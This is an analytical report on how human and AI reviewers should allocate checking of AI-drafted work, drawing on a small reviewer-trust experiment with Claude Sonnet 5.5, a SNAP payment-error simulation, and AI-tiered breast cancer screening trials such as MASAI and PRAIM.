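As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the work gets faster but no fewer errors escape, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. The number of escaped errors falls only once the error rate drops below 0.85%, where the reviewer has stopped checking. Until then, the office can reduce escaped errors by making errors easier to find, for example by linking every figure to its source document. Halving the time needed to find an error would also halve the share that escape.

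This result applies to reviewers who know the AI's error rate and cut their checking time as it falls. If an office keeps giving every file 10 minutes and its reviewers stay equally attentive, a better AI will leave fewer errors in the finished work. The exact numbers also depend on how reviewers search. Lijo found that if reviewers stop at the first error they find, errors escape in slightly more drafts as the AI improves, from 0.60% of drafts at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%. Nobody has tested the prediction on people.

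The model assumes that each further minute of review is as productive as the last. If that is true, one person reviewing for 20 minutes catches as many errors as two independent people reviewing for 10 minutes each. Adding a second reviewer catches more only if that person notices errors the first would miss no matter how long they looked, which is a reason to choose someone with different knowledge.

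### When reviewers trust the AI too much

A reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate will stop checking too soon. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task. But ten times as many errors escape, and after counting the harm they do, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per task overall. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes. These figures apply when the AI's error rate is well above the threshold. If an office is unsure of the rate, it should assume a high one.

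The office also needs strong evidence before it stops checking altogether. By the exact version of the rule of three, it has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. This assumes that auditors catch every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, the office has to check about 440 drafts.

An AI whose true error rate is below the threshold will often still fail this test. If the rate is 0.4%, less than half the threshold, the chance that all 352 drafts are free of errors is only about 24%. To recognise such an AI reliably, an office will need a larger sample that allows for a few errors. It would also have to repeat the test after any update that might change the error rate.

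Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received briefs with nine financial figures each, taken from company filings newer than its training data. Each brief had either no errors or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore save time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

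The reviewer followed Deming's rule very closely. When it was given the true error rate, it checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of its reviews. It checked none in three-quarters of reviews when the error rate was 2%, and all nine in every review when the rate was 10% or more.

Lijo then gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, it looked up nothing. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

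A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made no clear difference, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of these 40 reviews, the model flagged the figure as unverified but checked nothing. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it, so the failures all came from not looking one up.

This is a small experiment on one model, and the reviewer only did the arithmetic its instructions implied. People may respond differently to a stated error rate. But the result shows a danger in automated pipelines, where somebody may write an optimistic error rate into a reviewer's instructions and never update it. A simple precaution is to require a fixed number of checks regardless of the stated rate. One lookup would have been worthwhile even if the false 3% error rate had been correct. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors,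 so it would save an average of 0.03 × 0.32 × 600 = 5.8 minutes and take three.

Review can also be a waste when the AI is good enough. Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, neither Sonnet writing the brief alone nor Haiku writing it with Sonnet reviewing let an error through, but the version with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

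### Pointing reviewers to the likely error

So far, every reviewer has searched the whole file. Reviewers would catch more errors in the same hours if something could point them to the right part of it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food.

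States decide who receives SNAP benefits and how much they get, and until now the federal government has paid for all of the benefits. From October 2027, a state will have to pay at least 5% of the cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which gives them a strong reason to have an experienced reviewer check a caseworker's decision before the money goes out.

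Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to direct these reviewers. In the first, a statistical model uses features such as income and household size to rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers then search chosen parts of the riskiest cases, such as earned income or housing costs. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines both methods. Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, then search the riskiest of the unflagged cases.

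The simulation used federal records of cases that auditors had re-examined in detail. It covered the 27 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, whose initial error rates were at least 6%.

| Method | Assumed time per check | Assumed chance of correcting an error that is there | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | 10 minutes per part of the file | 50% | 25 of 27 |
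| AI flags | 5 minutes per flag | 80% | 19 of 27 |
| Combined | As above for each type of check | As above for each type of check | 26 of 27 |

Where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method, with reviewer time priced at $40 an hour. AI flags alone can't catch a job that the applicant never mentioned, because they are based only on the file. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags while the error rate was still above 6%. In California, using flags alone reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that using risk scores took.

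However, Chohlas-Wood assumed, without measuring, that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be real. Under these assumptions, a reviewer checking flags corrects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 errors every five minutes, or about 7.7 an hour. A reviewer searching parts of files without flags would find errors in at most three parts an hour, even if every part contained one. The assumptions therefore guarantee that checking flags is a better use of reviewers' time, and the simulation mainly shows how much each state would gain from it.

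When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions, but its advantage shrank. Risk scores cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method if ordinary searches corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%, and 3.5 times as much if each search took five minutes instead of ten. One state reported that its reviewers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, or about two and a half minutes for each. At that speed, and with the same success rates, risk scores would probably cost less than twice as much as the combined method.

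The simulation also did not vary the share of false flags separately. If only 20% of flags were real, reviewers checking them would correct about 1.9 errors an hour, fewer than the best possible result from an ordinary search. A state should measure the share of false flags on its own files before it pays for such a system.

Flags can only partly replace a search. In the main version of the combined method, reviewers check only the flagged discrepancy and don't search the rest of that file. This is one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. Searching the unflagged parts of risky cases as well brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but it usually took more reviewer time.

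Once a state's payment error rate is safely below the 6% threshold, correcting another error saves the state very little, though it may matter a great deal to the household. The rate also leaves out families whom the state wrongly refuses, and the simulation can't show whether more checking would delay benefits or lead to more demands for documents. A state that assigned its reviewers only to stay below the threshold could avoid the penalty and still make serious mistakes about who gets help.

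## What breast screening trials show about tiered review

The largest tests of using an AI score to decide how many people check each case come from breast cancer screening. Researchers can count missed cases more easily there than in most office work, because missed cancers usually come to light later.

### Double reading and interval cancers

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If both find something suspicious, or if they disagree, a discussion or an arbitrator usually settles the outcome, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

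The way two radiologists review each image varies from place to place. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) studied a Stockholm hospital where neither radiologist sees the other's reading. If either one marks an image as abnormal, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany, both original readers and a head radiologist take part in the discussion. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, which makes the second reading a primed check.

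The discussion removes many false alarms. In Stockholm, the two radiologists flagged 4,104 of 55,581 women. The discussion reduced this to 1,629 recalls, and 250 of these women had cancer.

A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that a second reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. That is about 44 more cancers for every 100,000 extra readings.

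Some cancers get past both readers. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting interval cancers is the closest screening comes to counting the errors that get past review, but most of these cancers aren't reading mistakes. When researchers look back at the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in only about 20–30% of cases.

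### How the MASAI trial sorted mammograms

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, recruited women at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned half of them to Skåne's usual double reading and half to a tiered procedure. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the tiers worked:

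1. An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms.
2. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to turn on only after reading the image without them.
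4. The system flagged images above 9.8 as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist who found a case difficult could refer it to a consensus meeting, even if nobody else had read it.

In practice, 7.2% of the images scored 10 and 1.2% were extra high risk. The AI failed to score 0.7%, which had the usual double reading. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

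| AI score | Share of women | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76.2% | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

The top tier contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. This probably overstates how well the AI separated cancers from healthy tissue, because images in the top tier also had a second reader and were read with more suspicion. The table leaves out any cancer in the low tier that the single radiologist missed.

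The radiologists did not just follow the AI. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra high risk.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The final results cover 105,915 women. The detection and workload figures come from Hernström and colleagues. The sensitivity and specificity figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

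| | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

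The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The trial did not measure how much time this saved.

The main question was whether fewer readings would mean more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The procedure narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

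The increase in sensitivity may partly reflect cancers that would never have made the woman ill, because sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found at screening. It is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the gap may be chance, but usual reading would probably have found many of the extra cancers at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Finding a cancer one round earlier can still be a benefit, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*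 points out that the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between single and double reading of mammograms, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have also started this kind of sorting.

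### Why detection rose

Removing a second reader from 92% of images can't by itself increase the number of cancers found. Images in the top tier had two readers in both groups, and all other images in the AI group had one reader fewer. If the gain is real, it must come from the radiologists' use of the AI's marks, its scores or both.

The marks could draw a radiologist's attention to something they had overlooked. Sorting also produces a group in which one woman in 14 has a detected cancer, without anyone having to plant cases, so the scores could counter the low-prevalence effect by making radiologists expect cancer. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores for this reason, hoping they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

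They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. That rules out only harm from extra false alarms, and a radiologist who relaxes on seeing a score of 2 will miss cancers instead. The interval cancer results make a large overall increase in missed cancers unlikely, but better reading in the top tier could have hidden worse reading in the low tier.

The comparison group may matter too, since independent pairs of readers might have found more cancers than Skåne's usual pairs. A third group, in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's scores and marks, would have shown how much the tiers alone helped or hurt.

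### AI in place of one radiologist

Dembrower and colleagues tested a different design in ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' readings. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's findings. The researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found among the same 55,581 women.

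| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Of the 269 cancers, two radiologists missed 19, while one radiologist and the AI missed eight. The AI alone missed 23, so pairing it with a radiologist helped mainly because the two missed different cancers. For every 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with the AI would save 100,000 radiologist readings and add about 1,560 discussions.

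Radiologists discussed every image the AI flagged, so even "AI alone" involves people. They also knew when two other radiologists had found nothing, which Dembrower and colleagues think made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. If so, the study underestimates the AI's performance.

A bigger limitation is that the study can't compare interval cancers between the combinations, which MASAI could do because it assigned women to separate groups. The study counts a cancer only if at least one of the three readers flagged it. The hospital also acted on every reader's flags, so a woman whose cancer only the AI flagged got treatment, and nobody can observe what would have happened to her under ordinary double reading.

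A much larger British trial is now testing the same replacement. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI, which saves no reading time. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found another 10. To find those 10, the screening team held 861 more discussions (61% more) and recalled 149 more women. That is about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each extra cancer.

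All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, though the numbers are small.

The extra discussions result partly from how the review is designed. Lehnen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a single radiologist, instead of a full conference, reviewed the images that only the AI had flagged, and detection still rose by 7%.

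An extra check can also use different evidence. This helps when a mammogram doesn't show a tumour, because looking at the same image again can't reveal it. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI identified women at high risk of cancer whose mammograms had looked clear to radiologists. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

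### Reassurance before reading, warnings after

PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, is the largest of these studies but not a randomised trial. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that two radiologists still read every image, and each could choose whether to use the AI for that image. The AI labelled images "normal" in the worklist if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist passed an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" then warned the radiologist and showed where to look.

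The warning appeared for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Some of these cancers might have been found without the warning, since the other radiologist could have flagged them.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists had used the AI more often for images it labelled normal, so the AI group contained more women who were unlikely to have cancer. Adjusting for this is reasonable, and the result held up in several checks, but it assumes the researchers accounted for every important reason radiologists chose the AI.

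More than half of the adjusted gain was in early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have spread. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) warns that confounding could explain why non-randomised studies show larger and more precise gains. That is a fair reason to be cautious about PRAIM, which was not randomised, but MASAI, the only randomised trial in the review, reported a larger gain.

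### Leaving the low tier unread

If radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, those in MASAI spent about 100 hours for each cancer they found among images with scores from 1 to 7, and about half an hour for each one in the top tier. This difference is an argument for skipping the low tier.

No group of women in these trials relied on the AI alone for a low-risk result. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the 154,891 images labelled normal. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those images, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in those images.

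In a Spanish trial, an AI procedure that excluded about two-thirds of mammograms from reading found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women than the usual double reading, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. But radiologists also double-read every image for comparison, so they could still catch a cancer the AI had dismissed.

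None of these studies tested a sampled audit either. If radiologists had read a random 5% of the MASAI images with scores from 1 to 7, the sample would have included an average of 0.3 of the six detected cancers, so such an audit would be useful only for monitoring the AI.

### Applying the results to other work

MASAI sorted mammograms into tiers by the probability of cancer rather than the consequence of an error, since a missed cancer is serious at any score. The trial is therefore evidence about which high-consequence decisions need a second review. It provides little evidence about the benefits office's 9,500 low-consequence decisions.

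For the 500 stopped benefits, the office could copy MASAI by reviewing every file once and giving a second review to the 36 files (7.2%) with the highest risk scores. The first reviewer misses two of the 10 errors. If 85% of the missed errors were in those 36 files, an independent second reviewer would catch about 1.4 of them, compared with 1.6 if the office reviewed all 500 files twice.

That is probably too optimistic, because errors that people miss may also be less likely to get a high score. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI version in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. At 45%, the second reviewer would catch about 0.7 errors a week.

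The plan still looks worthwhile under the costs assumed earlier. The 36 second reviews would cost £144 in reviewers' time and prevent about £1,080 of harm. Second reviews of the other 464 files would cost £1,856 and prevent about £1,320 of harm.

This calculation needs a score as good as the one in MASAI, and few offices will have one. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, the riskiest fifth of an AI's answers contained only about 40% of the wrong ones. Even a good score may not work equally well in another screening programme. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. On average, the AI would rank a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case 89% of the time, but in a new setting the figure could plausibly be from 73% to 96%.

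The results also depend on who does the reviewing. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that MASAI took place in one country with one AI system and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so an office that gives single reviews to its newest staff would be running a different system. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI as they get used to it, which a trial that recruited for 20 months could easily miss.

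People in other fields will also find it harder to learn whether the sorting works. Swedish researchers can look up a woman in a cancer registry two years later, however her mammogram was read, so they can find cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed. A benefits office has no such record and learns mainly about the errors that people report.

Even with a registry, MASAI needed 175 interval cancers to narrowly rule out a 20% increase. A benefits office comparing two review procedures that together let through one wrongly stopped benefit a week would need more than three years to record 175 such errors, assuming it found every one.
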